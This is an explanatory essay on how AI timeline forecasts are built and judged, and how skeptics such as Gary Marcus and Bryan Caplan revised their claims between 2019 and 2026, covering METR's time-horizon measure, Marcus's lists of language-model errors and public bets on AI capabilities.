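# How long-timeline AI forecasters revised their views, 2019 to 2026

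## What a timeline forecast is and how to judge a revision

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) or a similar milestone will arrive. AGI means AI that matches people across nearly all cognitive tasks. Between 2019 and 2026, many researchers, company executives and forecasters published timelines, and a good number later moved their dates earlier or later. People who expected AGI to be far off also tended to name things that language models (neural networks trained to predict text, such as GPT and Claude) could not do. Some of those claims held up and others did not, but it is often hard to tell which because the original wording was loose.

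### The parts of a forecast

A complete forecast includes a milestone, a definition of it, a probability and a year. "A 50% chance by 2040 of AGI, meaning AI that could do most remote jobs" has all four. But people mostly quote only a year. By convention this is the median, the year by which the forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance the milestone will have been reached.

Two forecasters who expect the same future can still give dates many years apart, often because they define AGI differently. The Indian Express, in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, described AGI as the level at which automated systems outperform humans on most tasks. The blog Second Thoughts, in *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, used the term for AI that could replace most workers, or at least most remote workers. Surveys of researchers use a stricter term, high-level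 machine intelligence, meaning unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Because this definition requires every task, a single trade that is hard to automate, such as plumbing, can delay the milestone for years. The same person can therefore give it a later date than AGI without contradiction.

Probabilities cause just as much confusion, because two people with the same forecast can sound as if they disagree. Suppose both think AGI has a 10% chance of arriving by 2029, 50% by 2040 and 75% by 2060. One wants governments to prepare and says that AGI could be here by 2029. The other is tired of hype and says that it may well not come before 2040. In November 2026, the Mother Jones article *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* quoted Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, on "a reasonable chance"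 of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people. His statement describes the early tail of a distribution, and a median can't be inferred from it. The same article put the consensus among people who share his worries at a few years.

Scenarios can mislead in a similar way. *AI 2027* is a story by the forecasting group AI Futures Project about AI research automating itself. According to the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, its writers expected a superhuman coder about a year and a half later than one appears in the story.

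A median can also move later when nobody changes their mind. Suppose 2029 passes without AGI. The two imaginary forecasters must drop the 10% they had placed before that date, and half of the remaining 90% falls before the point where their old curve reached 55%. If the curve is a straight line between 2040 and 2060, their new median is 2044. So a median that slips slightly as years pass without AGI is not a revision, and one that stays the same is a small move toward shorter timelines. Larger jumps need another explanation. According to 80,000 Hours, the date for strong AGI on the forecasting site Metaculus moved from July 2031 to November 2033 over roughly the course of 2025, a larger shift than one year without AGI would normally cause.

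### Four kinds of skeptical claim

Skeptics of short timelines make four kinds of claim, often together. Capability claims are about whether a kind of system can do a named task. Mechanism claims are about how the system works inside, for instance that it has no model of the world. The third kind is about dates, and the fourth is about economic effects, such as changes in jobs, output, or how widely firms will use the technology.

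Evidence can refute one of these and leave the others standing. Take an invented critic, Marta, who writes in 2021 that no language model will ever plan a rail trip through three cities from a timetable, because language models store only which words tend to follow which and have no model of time or place. She adds that AGI will not come before 2060, and that travel agencies will employ as many people in 2030 as they do now. In 2025 a researcher writes a hundred new timetables and a model plans 97 of the trips correctly. (The timetables have to be new, to rule out contamination, which is the presence of test questions or their answers in a model's training data.)

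Marta's capability claim is false. Her mechanism claim is now less likely to be true, because she used it to predict that the model would fail, but it could still be right. The model may have learned a routine for timetables without anything she would call a model of time, and only examining the inside of the network or running much odder tests could settle that. Whether she should change her 2060 forecast depends on how she reached it. If she based it on the cost of computer chips, the timetable results barely affect it. The travel agencies may still keep all their staff, because customers want somebody to phone when a train doesn't arrive.

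It would be a mistake for Marta to announce that she has been wrong about everything, or to carry on as though nothing had happened just because her mechanism claim is still technically open. The gap between capability and economic effect is wide in practice. 80,000 Hours cites the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's remark that models grow more impressive at the pace that people with short timelines predict, and more useful at the pace that people with long timelines predict.

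### A test for revisions

The cases in the following sections go through the same four questions.

1. What did the person say, and when? The exact words matter, with their date and definition, since both admirers and opponents tend to sharpen a claim when they retell it.
2. What would have counted against it? Ideally the speaker named this in advance. Otherwise the wording has to serve. One clean success refutes "cannot"; "cannot reliably" calls for a success rate, and a claim about the economy for figures on jobs or output.
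3. What happened? This includes whether the task was really the one in the claim, and who was in a position to check.
4. Did the speaker say that the result changed anything?

Outsiders sometimes cannot do the checking in question 3. According to The Indian Express, METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, reported on November 5, 2026 that benchmark scores at the AI company Anthropic had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI, but Rodriguez notes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind that number. A forecaster can reasonably give such a result some weight, but less than a result that anyone could reproduce.

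Question 4 has more than two possible answers. A speaker can concede the point and move the date, or concede it and keep the date for a stated reason, and both are respectable. People often use the term "goalpost-moving" too broadly. Replacing a test with a harder one after a system passes it is goalpost-moving only if the speaker doesn't admit that the pass counts as evidence.

For example, Wiblin (2026) recalls that in October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents (language models that act through tools such as a code editor) "slop", and two months later called them "alien tools" that were "rocking the profession". Wiblin doesn't report Karpathy naming a test beforehand, so his own experience as a programmer has to stand in for one, which is a weakness. But he reversed himself publicly and quickly, so he does well on question 4. Both remarks were about what existing agents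 could do, so the reversal by itself gives no new date for AGI.

A revision is much easier to judge when the forecaster gives a reason specific enough to check. 80,000 Hours explains that many people lengthened their timelines in 2025 because reasoning models improved less broadly than forecasters had hoped. Developers train these models further by reinforcement learning to work through long chains of steps before answering. Their gains in mathematics and coding, where a computer can check the answer, mostly did not carry over to messier work such as booking a flight. By February 2026 opinion had shifted back towards shorter timelines, and 80,000 Hours added a warning that both shifts had probably gone too far.

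### How far a surprise should move a belief

Suppose a skeptic's view gives some event a 5% chance of happening within three years and a believer's view gives it 50%. It happens. Bayes' rule says that the odds between the two views should change by the ratio of the probabilities they gave to what occurred:

$$\frac{P(\text{believer}\mid E)}{P(\text{skeptic}\mid E)} = \frac{P(\text{believer})}{P(\text{skeptic})}\times\frac{0.50}{0.05}$$

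The ratio is 10. An onlooker who started at even odds should now put 10/11, or 91%, on the believer's view. One who gave that view 10% should move to 53%, because odds of 1 to 9 become 10 to 9. One who gave it 1% should move to only 9%. That last onlooker can consistently remain a skeptic, but her credence in the believer's view should still rise ninefold.

The change should also affect what people expect next. For the onlooker who started at 90%, the chance of an event of this sort within three years rises from 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 50% = 9.5% to about 29%.

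If the three years had passed without the event, the skeptic would have gained by a smaller factor, 0.95/0.50 = 1.9, which would raise an onlooker's confidence in the skeptic from 50% to 66%. It would take four such results to outweigh one in which the event happened.

Two things shrink the factor of 10 in real cases. First, the skeptic may have given the event a 40% chance instead of 5%. The ratio is then 1.25, and hardly anyone needs to revise their forecast. I think this is the main point of disagreement in most disputes over particular skeptics, because few of them wrote down a number and their critics assume a low one. Second, surprises come in clusters. Three independent events, each given 5% on one view and 50% on the other, would multiply to a factor of 1,000, but if a single advance in training produced all three, they count for little more than one event.

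### METR's time horizon

The most cited yardstick for progress since 2019 is METR's time horizon: the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a set success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method. METR pays professionals to do self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs an AI agent six times on each task and fits a logistic curve for the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*:

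$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a-b\ln t)}}$$

Here *a* and *b* are numbers fitted to each model. The 50% horizon is the *t* at which *p* equals one half, which is $e^{a/b}$. The 80% horizon is shorter, $e^{(a-\ln 4)/b}$.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. Nor does it mean that the agent can do whatever a person does in two hours, since METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire with little context could finish in that time. Success is also uneven. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on the first version of the task suite, and it always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near that length and always failed on another third.

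Individual time-horizon estimates are imprecise. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a time horizon of 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. In March 2026, METR (2026) fixed a modelling mistake and lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20%. The trend is more robust. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation he tried, although a systematic error in the human completion times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The same proportional increase in time horizon can also be harder to achieve at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for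 AI was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, so a tenfold increase from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its time horizon estimates and warned that readings above 16 hours are unreliable on its task suite. The 50% horizon of the best models is therefore best read as at least about 16 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which METR published on November 20, 2026, updates the estimates with longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays MIT Technology Review's reporting, some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models do worse on work that calls for judgment. When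 METR had models design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful.

Higher figures in circulation are extrapolations. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reports an estimate of 30 to 40 hours by Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, who worked from Anthropic's internal capability index. Naam objects that models do far worse on real work in company data, with 80% success on tasks of around nine minutes at Google and, after his adjustments, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Part of the gap arises because task length is measured by how long people take, and insiders, who know their own code, finish faster than METR's contractors. Naam thinks the gap is too large for this to explain all of it.

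None of this directly gives a date for AGI. METR (2026) accepts that there is a good argument that AGI would have an infinite horizon. The curve would then have to bend upward at some point, but METR has little data on how sharply.

### What AI systems could do, 2019 to 2026

The horizons below are METR's 50% values, as Lee gives them, except for GPT-2, whose value comes from METR's first suite.

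- 2019: OpenAI's GPT-2 could barely get through a coherent paragraph. Its horizon was 2 seconds.
- 2022: GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, reached about 30 seconds.
- March 2023: GPT-4 reached 4 minutes.
- Late 2023: Claude was a text chatbot that, as Rodriguez recalls, could neither look at a photo nor search the internet.
- December 2024: o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, reached 40 minutes.
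- Early 2025: Claude 3.7 Sonnet could write complex programs in one go.
- August 2025: GPT-5 reached 3 hours.
- Late 2025: Anthropic said that Claude had worked alone for more than 30 hours and built a workplace chat app.
- February 2026: Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours.
- October 2026: OpenAI's agents completed 46% of in-house research tasks of two to four hours without help, up from 23% in March, according to figures from OpenAI in iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). OpenAI cautions that staff may have changed which tasks they hand over.
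- November 2026: OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which by its own count answered 62.5% of a set of financial-analysis questions correctly on all five attempts, as IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports. The research group Epoch AI tried Astra and five other models on its own staff's work, and Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none met the standard it sets for employees.

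Lean is a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a mathematical proof. Even if a proof passes, people still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the theorem they had in mind. This applies to the claimed Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, produced with Claude, that the blogger thezvi mentioned in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* in November 2026.

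## Gary Marcus's lists of questions that language models got wrong

Gary Marcus is a cognitive scientist, an emeritus professor at New York University and probably the best-known critic of the idea that language models lead to AGI. Since 2019 he has published questions that current models get wrong and argued that the mistakes show the models don't understand the world. Several people have put these questions to later models, which get most of them right. Marcus accepts this but says it doesn't affect his main claim. Whether that response is justified depends on what the questions could have shown.

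### The GPT-2 questions

In January 2020 Marcus published *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence* in The Gradient, an online magazine about AI. He treated OpenAI's GPT-2 as a test of an old dispute about the mind. Nativists such as the linguist Noam Chomsky hold that people start life with some built-in structure for language, objects, space and time, while empiricists, in the tradition of John Locke, hold that nearly everything comes from experience. GPT-2 had no built-in grammar or idea of an object. OpenAI had fitted its 1.5 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) to 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million websites. Marcus reasoned that if Locke was right, a system like this should come to understand language.

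GPT-2 got Marcus's first questions about languages right. After a sentence about growing up in Athens and the words "I speak fluent", it continued with "Greek", and it also gave the right languages for Rome, Rio de Janeiro and Shanghai. Marcus then tried five smaller places, and it got only Figueres in Spain right. It said that someone from Mykonos spoke fluent Creole and someone from Hamburg spoke fluent English. It also said that two trophies on a table plus one more made five, and that four plates with one cookie each held 24 cookies. In another prompt, Marcus stated that Delphi is in Greece and asked which language a man from Delphi most likely speaks. The three answers he printed were Greek, Latin and Coptic Arabic. GPT-2 scored about 20.6% on a pilot benchmark Marcus made.

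Marcus concluded that predicting the next word is not the same as understanding, because knowing that a number should come next is different from working out how many trophies there are. He also concluded that, after so much money and data, it was time to consider investing in different approaches. Only the second conclusion is about the future, and he gave no year and named no task that a bigger GPT would still fail. GPT-2 did get these questions wrong, so a later model's correct answers would not refute what he wrote about GPT-2.

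### How Marcus and Davis chose the GPT-3 questions

OpenAI announced GPT-3 a few months later. Marcus and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, asked for access and didn't get it, so a colleague, Douglas Summers-Stay, ran their prompts for them. *GPT-3, Bloviator*, published in MIT Technology Review in August 2020, listed six of the prompts that GPT-3 had failed. Marcus and Davis wrote that they doubted GPT-3 was an important step toward AGI.

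In one prompt, a thirsty person with a cold pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." In another, a dining table is wider than the doorway, and GPT-3 suggested cutting the door in half with a table saw and removing the top half. In a third, someone who has left their clothes at the dry cleaner's and not picked them up asks where the clothes are. GPT-3 answered, "I have a lot of clothes."

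The full record, *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* (Marcus and Davis, 2020), is much more informative than the article. It lists 157 tests, of which Marcus and Davis marked 71 as successes, 70 as failures and 16 as flawed. They designed the questions to be hard for the technology of the time. They tried them on AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on some version of GPT-3, and dropped every question the game answered reasonably, without keeping a record of them. They call their own totals "essentially meaningless" and discourage anyone from using the set to measure progress.

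They are right about the totals. The game's version of GPT-3 had already failed every question on the list, so the 45% success rate mostly reflects the differences between that version and the plain one, plus chance. If the two had been identical and had always given the same answer, the list would contain no successes. The published record would look the same whether Marcus and Davis had thrown out 20 questions or 2,000, so nobody can work out a failure rate from it.

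GPT-3's answers also depended on its settings. Summers-Stay ran nearly every prompt twice, once so that GPT-3 always gave its most probable continuation and once with some randomness. The sawn door came from the first setting. With randomness, GPT-3 wrote that the table would have to come apart, which Marcus and Davis marked as a success. For a prompt about stirring lemonade with a cigarette, the most probable continuation was fine (the butt gets stuck in the glass), but the random one drifted to the Cremation Association of North America. The article printed the failure in both cases. Marcus and Davis published the whole record alongside it, but someone who read only the article would have thought that GPT-3 couldn't solve the table problem.

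They also graded strictly. In one prompt, a diner without a spoon tries to drink soup with his eyeglasses. GPT-3 had him ask a neighbour to share a spoon, and they marked this as a failure because no one does that in a restaurant.

A set like this can show that GPT-3 fails on some physical, social and biological questions, which is enough to refute the claim that it is reliable. The article's best argument is that GPT-3 is unreliable because users can't know beforehand which wording will work. Marcus and Davis found that it got the grape juice question right when they recast it as a multiple-choice question about dangerous mixtures. But the set can't show how often GPT-3 fails on ordinary questions, whether it fails more often than a person would, or what a larger model will do.

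### Alexander's argument that scale fixes each list

In June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander argued in *My Bet*, published on Astral Codex Ten, that the lists were part of a recurring cycle. A company releases an impressive model. Someone, usually Marcus, shows that it fails at trivial tasks and says that those tasks need true intelligence. Within a few months or years a bigger model of the same type can do them, and the critics find slightly harder ones.

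Alexander tested this by giving the old questions to the newest version of GPT-3. It got between five and seven of the nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed, depending on how strictly one grades. It now answered that two trophies plus one made three, and that four plates held four cookies. Alexander gave it four and a half out of six on the prompts from the GPT-3 article. It correctly answered that the clothes were at the dry cleaner's and that the table would fit through the doorway with its legs off. The half point was for a prompt about a lawyer with stained trousers who decides to wear a bathing suit to court. GPT-3's answer still had him wearing it there, but added that this would not normally be acceptable.

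Some of the remaining errors are debatable. The new model still answered that a person from Trenton, New Jersey, speaks fluent Spanish, but Alexander points out that Americans who mention being fluent in a language rarely mean English. When he asked for the person's most likely first language, the model answered English.

He acknowledged that the fixes don't prove Marcus wrong, because a better version of ELIZA, the keyword-matching chatbot of the 1960s, could fix any particular failure without being intelligent. But the fixes do show that none of the failures Marcus listed identified what models supposedly lack.

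Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, objected that by testing only old failures Alexander could detect improvement but not deterioration. This can greatly exaggerate progress. Suppose a model gets each of 100 questions right half the time, at random. If it is asked them all once and then retested on the 50 or so it missed, it will get about 25 of those right. It will seem to have improved on half of its failures, though it hasn't changed. Alexander's test ran this risk, since at least two of the six printed failures (the table and the lemonade) had already come out right in 2020 under the other setting.

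Davis and Marcus reran the whole set, 80 prompts after they removed duplicates, and got 40 successes, 32 failures and 8 flawed answers. The success rate was 50%, against 45% two years earlier, a difference that could easily be chance in samples of this size. Some answers got worse, such as when GPT-3 was asked how many frogs were on a log after two of the six left and three joined. It had correctly answered seven in 2020 but now answered five. On Alexander's six prompts, their own run gave three successes, one flawed answer and two failures. They say the errors had become subtler and the bizarre tangents had mostly gone, which strict pass/fail scoring doesn't measure.

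Davis and Marcus had the stronger argument about method, but Alexander better predicted what would happen next. In 2023 a user of the forum LessWrong put the 15 questions from Alexander's post to GPT-4 and reported in *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* that it answered all 15 correctly, which is too many for luck on a second attempt to explain.

### Which of Marcus's replies can be tested

Marcus answered Alexander within a day in *What does it mean when an AI fails?* He agreed that the models had improved and were more likely to answer any given question correctly. But he argued that the general problems remained, because the models still had no cognitive models of the world, only more data about how people use words. He added that the training data, which companies keep secret, may have included published examples.

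The point about training data is easy to test by changing the wording of the questions and seeing if the answers get worse. A few people have done this on a small scale.

- Alexander tried a conceptually similar question alongside each GPT-2 prompt and concluded that OpenAI had not simply added Marcus's examples.
- A LessWrong user, in *Is GPT-3 capable of reasoning?*, put versions of the GPT-2 questions to GPT-3 inside a scene in which the physicist Stephen Hawking answers them, for example with two plates of cookies instead of four. GPT-3 handled all of them well.
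- A commenter on the GPT-4 post rephrased a couple of the examples and found that GPT-4 did just as well.

None of these is a systematic test, since each covers a handful of questions graded by the person who asked them. But their results agree with each other and with the rerun by Davis and Marcus. Davis and Marcus's entire list had been online since August 2020, and in June 2022 GPT-3 still got only half of it right. If leaked questions had helped much, it should have scored higher.

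GPT-4's case is less clear because its training data is more recent. Another commenter observed that the circulating blog posts mostly contained the models' wrong answers, so copying from them would reproduce the mistakes. But the 2020 article gives two sensible ways to get the table through the door, tipping it on its side or taking off the legs, and in 2022 GPT-3 gave one to Alexander and the other to Davis and Marcus. These are also the two obvious solutions, so only new questions could show whether the models had copied their answers.

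Marcus's more important reply, that the underlying unreliability remains, is harder to test. He offered to bet that he and Davis, given unrestricted access to GPT-4, would find many failures of physical, temporal and causal reasoning within a day, provided it was basically the same design with more data. Alexander declined in a second post on Astral Codex Ten because he expected them to succeed, as nearly everyone would have. The bet would come out the same way even if models had become far more reliable. If a model erred on 1% of difficult prompts instead of 50%, two people trying 500 of them in a day would still find about five errors.

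This is also why new failures tell us little by themselves. In 2022, users discovered that adding "let's think step by step" to a prompt improved GPT-3's results. Davis got a wrong answer on his first try with the phrase, when GPT-3 reasoned that a cow that died yesterday would be alive again nine months from now. In *Some more GPT-3 Experiments*, Davis (2022) says that the results he posted are "somewhat cherry-picked for failure" and that he left out about ten correct answers to one story. After GPT-4 came out, Marcus said it was undoubtedly better than GPT-3 but complained that it couldn't understand the word "third". It did go wrong on requests such as naming the third letter of the third word of a sentence. Several commenters blamed the way models take in text, in chunks rather than letter by letter, and some noticed that the answers improved within weeks.

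A testable version of Marcus's claim would be about error rates. Somebody would write new questions for each model by a fixed recipe, give the same questions to people, and have graders mark the answers without knowing which came from the model. If the model's error rate stopped falling while it was still well above the human rate, Marcus would be right about reliability, even if newer models answered his old questions correctly. Alexander did a very rough version of the human comparison by asking a five-year-old the questions, and she got 73% to GPT-3's 63%. He argued that nobody concludes from a child's mistakes that she lacks some special faculty that no amount of growth will supply.

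That is the real disagreement between them. Marcus thinks that modelling the world is a distinct ability, which somebody will have to build in. Alexander suspects that it's what pattern-matching turns into with enough scale, though he put himself close to 50-50. He noted that GPT-2 had about a billion parameters and GPT-3 about 100 billion, against perhaps 100 trillion for the brain (a comparison he calls irresponsible), and asked why the improvement should stop just short of human level. He also gave probabilities, which Marcus's articles on GPT-2 and GPT-3 do not:

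- 97% that before 2030 someone releases a language model that Marcus admits is significantly better
- 66% that before 2030 one makes few or no embarrassing errors in practical reasoning, for example by beating a ten-year-old on such questions
- 90% that AGI, when it comes, descends in some important way from the deep learning behind GPT-3
- 66% that it does so without anyone deliberately adding the symbolic systems that Marcus recommends

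### The table of US states

In February 2025 Marcus tried a different sort of task, which he describes in *ChatGPT in Shambles*. He asked ChatGPT for a table of US states with population, area and median household income, then for an extra column on population density. More than half of the states were missing, including Florida. When he pointed this out, ChatGPT apologised and produced a much longer list that omitted Alaska. It restored Alaska after another query and another apology. He then asked about Canadian provinces and the number of vowels in each name, and ChatGPT did badly on that too.

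Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours replied within about a week. Marcus had used the free version of ChatGPT, which ran GPT-4o, a model from May 2024. Todd gave the task to o1, a reasoning model that came with a $20 monthly subscription. It listed all 50 states and added the density column correctly. Todd was losing patience, so he tried the vowel request on the US states instead of the provinces, and o1 got that right too. He said there were probably still some mistakes in the data, and agreed with Marcus that agents weren't yet working well.

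Todd's test is good evidence that Marcus supported a conclusion about AGI with the failures of a model already behind the frontier, when a better one was available by subscription. Three requests by one user can't establish that o1 was reliable, however, and Marcus's post accurately described what a free user would have got. Marcus ran a similar test in *ChatGPT Blows Mapmaking 101*, asking for a map of states with major ports and above-average income. ChatGPT highlighted Illinois, which was absent from its own table of data.

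The tasks had changed by then. In 2020 Marcus was asking how many cookies there are on four plates. By 2025 he was asking for 50 rows of statistics with no omissions, which tests carefulness over a long answer more than common sense. This isn't goalpost-moving in the sense used here, because harder tests are a reasonable response to better models and Marcus had conceded the earlier improvements in 2022. He says the goalposts have been the same since *Rebooting AI*, his 2019 book with Davis. That is fair for his general topics, but the tasks on which he finds failures have become much harder.

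### What he predicted about scaling, hallucination and hybrids

Marcus's most famous statement about the future is the title of his March 2022 Nautilus essay, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. In the text, he wrote more cautiously that the field "may already be running into scaling limits" and was "perhaps" approaching diminishing returns. In 2020, OpenAI researchers had found that language models get better at predicting words, along a smooth curve, as developers add data and computing power. Marcus objected that predicting words isn't comprehension, and that such curves are observed patterns that can stop holding, as happened with the steady improvement of computer chips. He cited work from DeepMind and Google in which larger models had improved little on truthfulness, reasoning and common sense.

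Most of his examples were old or came from fields other than language. He repeated the grape juice question. He also described a Tesla in self-driving mode that failed to recognise a person holding a stop sign in the road, and an image classifier that labelled an apple an iPod because someone had stuck a piece of paper reading "iPod" on it.

The title was wrong as a forecast that language models would soon stop improving. GPT-4 arrived a year later, and METR's time horizons have since grown from under a minute to many hours. Marcus has since told Communications of the ACM that the essay was about why scaling wouldn't get us to AGI. That is a fair summary of part of the essay, and nothing has refuted the claim, but it is much safer than the one most readers took from the title. It is also hard to refute now, because developers since o1 have added long reinforcement learning on top of larger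 models, so if AGI does arrive Marcus can say that it wasn't pure scaling. Todd's answer was that reasoning models are still fundamentally language models with extra training. The headline of a February 2025 commentary by Marcus, listed on Fortune's *Gary Marcus* page, included the claim that "pure scaling has failed to produce AGI".

Marcus's record is better on hallucination, meaning confident false statements. He wrote in 2022 that he would be very surprised if GPT-4 weren't unreliable too, and it turned out to be. Models in late 2026 still give inconsistent answers, as GPT-6.2 Astra did in financial analysis, but on questions far harder than any on the 2020 lists.

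Marcus's proposed remedy is neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with the explicit symbols and rules used in ordinary software. In the Nautilus essay, he argued that much human knowledge exists only in symbolic form, that deep learning struggles even with arithmetic, that symbols allow more systematic reasoning and formal checking, and that neural networks are black boxes. He also pointed to a 2021 competition in the dungeon game NetHack, where a purely symbolic program beat the best deep learning entry by 3 to 1. NetHack generates a new dungeon for every game, so a program can't win by memorising.

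The reason about arithmetic has held up worst, since mathematics is one of the areas where reasoning models have improved most. The general forecast is hard to score because the term is so broad. Marcus counts DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo as a hybrid because it combined neural networks with a symbolic search through possible moves. By that standard, a language model that writes a proof for Lean to check might well count too, and his prediction is coming true. If engineers must build knowledge of objects and causes into a system by hand for it to count, there is much less evidence for his prediction.

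### His own scoring and his AGI dates

At the end of 2025, Marcus reviewed the year and counted 16 of his 17 "high confidence" predictions as correct. He wrote, among other things, that AGI didn't arrive, GPT-5 was underwhelming and still hallucinated, agents weren't reliable, few AI companies apart from Nvidia made a profit, and no system solved more than four of the tasks in his bet with the policy researcher Miles Brundage.

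The score is probably a reasonable count, but it is weaker evidence of forecasting skill than it seems. Marcus graded himself, and "underwhelming" has no clear criterion (GPT-5 had the longest time horizon METR had measured up to then). Several of his predictions were that something difficult would not happen within twelve months, and a forecaster can get many of those right under almost any view of AGI. Someone whose median date for AGI was 2032 would also have bet against it arriving in 2025. Testing whether Marcus forecasts better than his opponents would require predictions to which they gave different probabilities.

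Marcus expected his predictions for 2026 to be less accurate, because he thought the field had become more open to new ideas. Among other things, he predicted that home robots would remain mostly demonstrations, that work on neurosymbolic AI and world models would increase, and that people would see 2025 as the peak of a bubble.

His statements about when AGI will arrive, in order:

- 2020: Marcus and Davis doubted that GPT-3 was an important step toward it. They gave no year.
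- 2022: He offered Elon Musk a bet against AGI by 2029, which the section on public bets covers.
- End of 2025: No AGI in 2026 or 2027.
- 2026, shortly after Google's I/O conference: No AGI this decade, and "not even close".

In these statements, Marcus predicts when AGI won't come, so they don't amount to a median. They are consistent with each other, which suggests he hasn't changed his timeline since 2022.

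For the last statement, Marcus (2026), in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, adopts the definition that Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, gave in January 2026: a system with all the cognitive capabilities of humans, including the ability to come up with something like general relativity or a new genre of art. An AI that could do nearly every office job but had never produced a new theory of physics would not meet this definition, so Marcus's date is compatible with very large economic effects before 2030.

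In January, Hassabis said AGI was five to ten years away, which Marcus interprets as 2031 to 2036. By I/O, Hassabis was saying 2030, plus or minus a year. Marcus wrote that he was "100%" with the earlier, more conservative Hassabis. If Marcus was agreeing with the dates as well as the definition of AGI, then the most prominent critic of language models expects AGI within about ten years. But his sentence commits him only to AGI not arriving before 2031, and he may have meant no more than that.

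## Public bets on what AI would do by a set date

Marcus's articles left room to argue about what he had predicted. A bet leaves less room, because both sides agree on a test, a date and usually a judge before they know the result. In the best-known AI bets that have ended, the side that expected less from AI lost every time. But most of the losers had bet at even odds, and losing an even bet is much weaker evidence against the loser's view than people tend to assume.

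### Bryan Caplan's economics exams

Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, bets on public controversies, usually against claims he finds exaggerated. By his count in The Guardian's *This economist won every bet he made on the future* (2023), he had won all 23 of his settled bets. After his colleague Alex Tabarrok assured him that AI could already beat most of their economics students, Caplan gave ChatGPT his latest labour economics midterm in January 2023 and marked it 31 out of 100, a D. He didn't expect much improvement soon because he thought at least 95% of new technologies grossly overpromise, as he wrote in *AI Bet!* (Caplan, 2023).

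Matthew Barnett, then a researcher at Epoch AI, disagreed, and they settled on these terms:

- By January 30, 2029, Caplan gives his six most recent midterms to an AI of Barnett's choice, which gets one attempt at each.
- Barnett wins if it earns an A or A- on at least five.
- The stake is $500 on each side, and Barnett paid his in advance.
- Caplan does the grading. Barnett can appeal to Tabarrok, who may throw out an exam and substitute the one before it.

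GPT-4 came out two months later, and a reader ran the same midterm through it. Caplan gave it 73 out of 100, which would have been the fourth-highest score in the class (*GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*). He first suspected that the training data included his blog post, so he tried a midterm from a new course, with no earlier exams for the model to have seen. GPT-4 got the top score, 74 out of 90 (*GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*).

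Caplan graded the exams despite having money on a low mark, but his opponent, Barnett, was a harsher grader. In *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*, Barnett ran the first exam separately and gave it 66. He awarded 17 of the 40 points on the two longest questions, where Caplan had awarded 32. GPT-4's answers also differed between runs. On a true-or-false question about credit markets, it correctly chose "true" for Barnett and wrongly chose "false" for Caplan. Such luck matters when there is only one attempt per exam, and it was Caplan's reason for not conceding. He put his remaining chance of winning at 10–15%.

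Caplan also wrote that he would have expected a C in 2023, a B in 2026 and an even mix of As and Bs by 2029. If each of six exams has an independent 50% chance of an A, the chance of at least five As is 7/64, or 11%. So by his own figures, his chance of winning fell from about 89% to 10–15% in three months. He admitted that base rates had "clearly failed" him.

Caplan openly dropped his claim about what AI could do but still expected its effects to spread slowly. He told The Guardian that the economic effects would be bigger and come sooner than he had thought, but that he had been expecting almost none, so ten times as much might still not be huge. He pointed out that reliable phone calls to Europe came about 80 years after the first telephones. He later bet Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, $5,000 against $1,000 that AI would not drastically change world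 output by the end of 2044. *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* compares AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to have their full effect.

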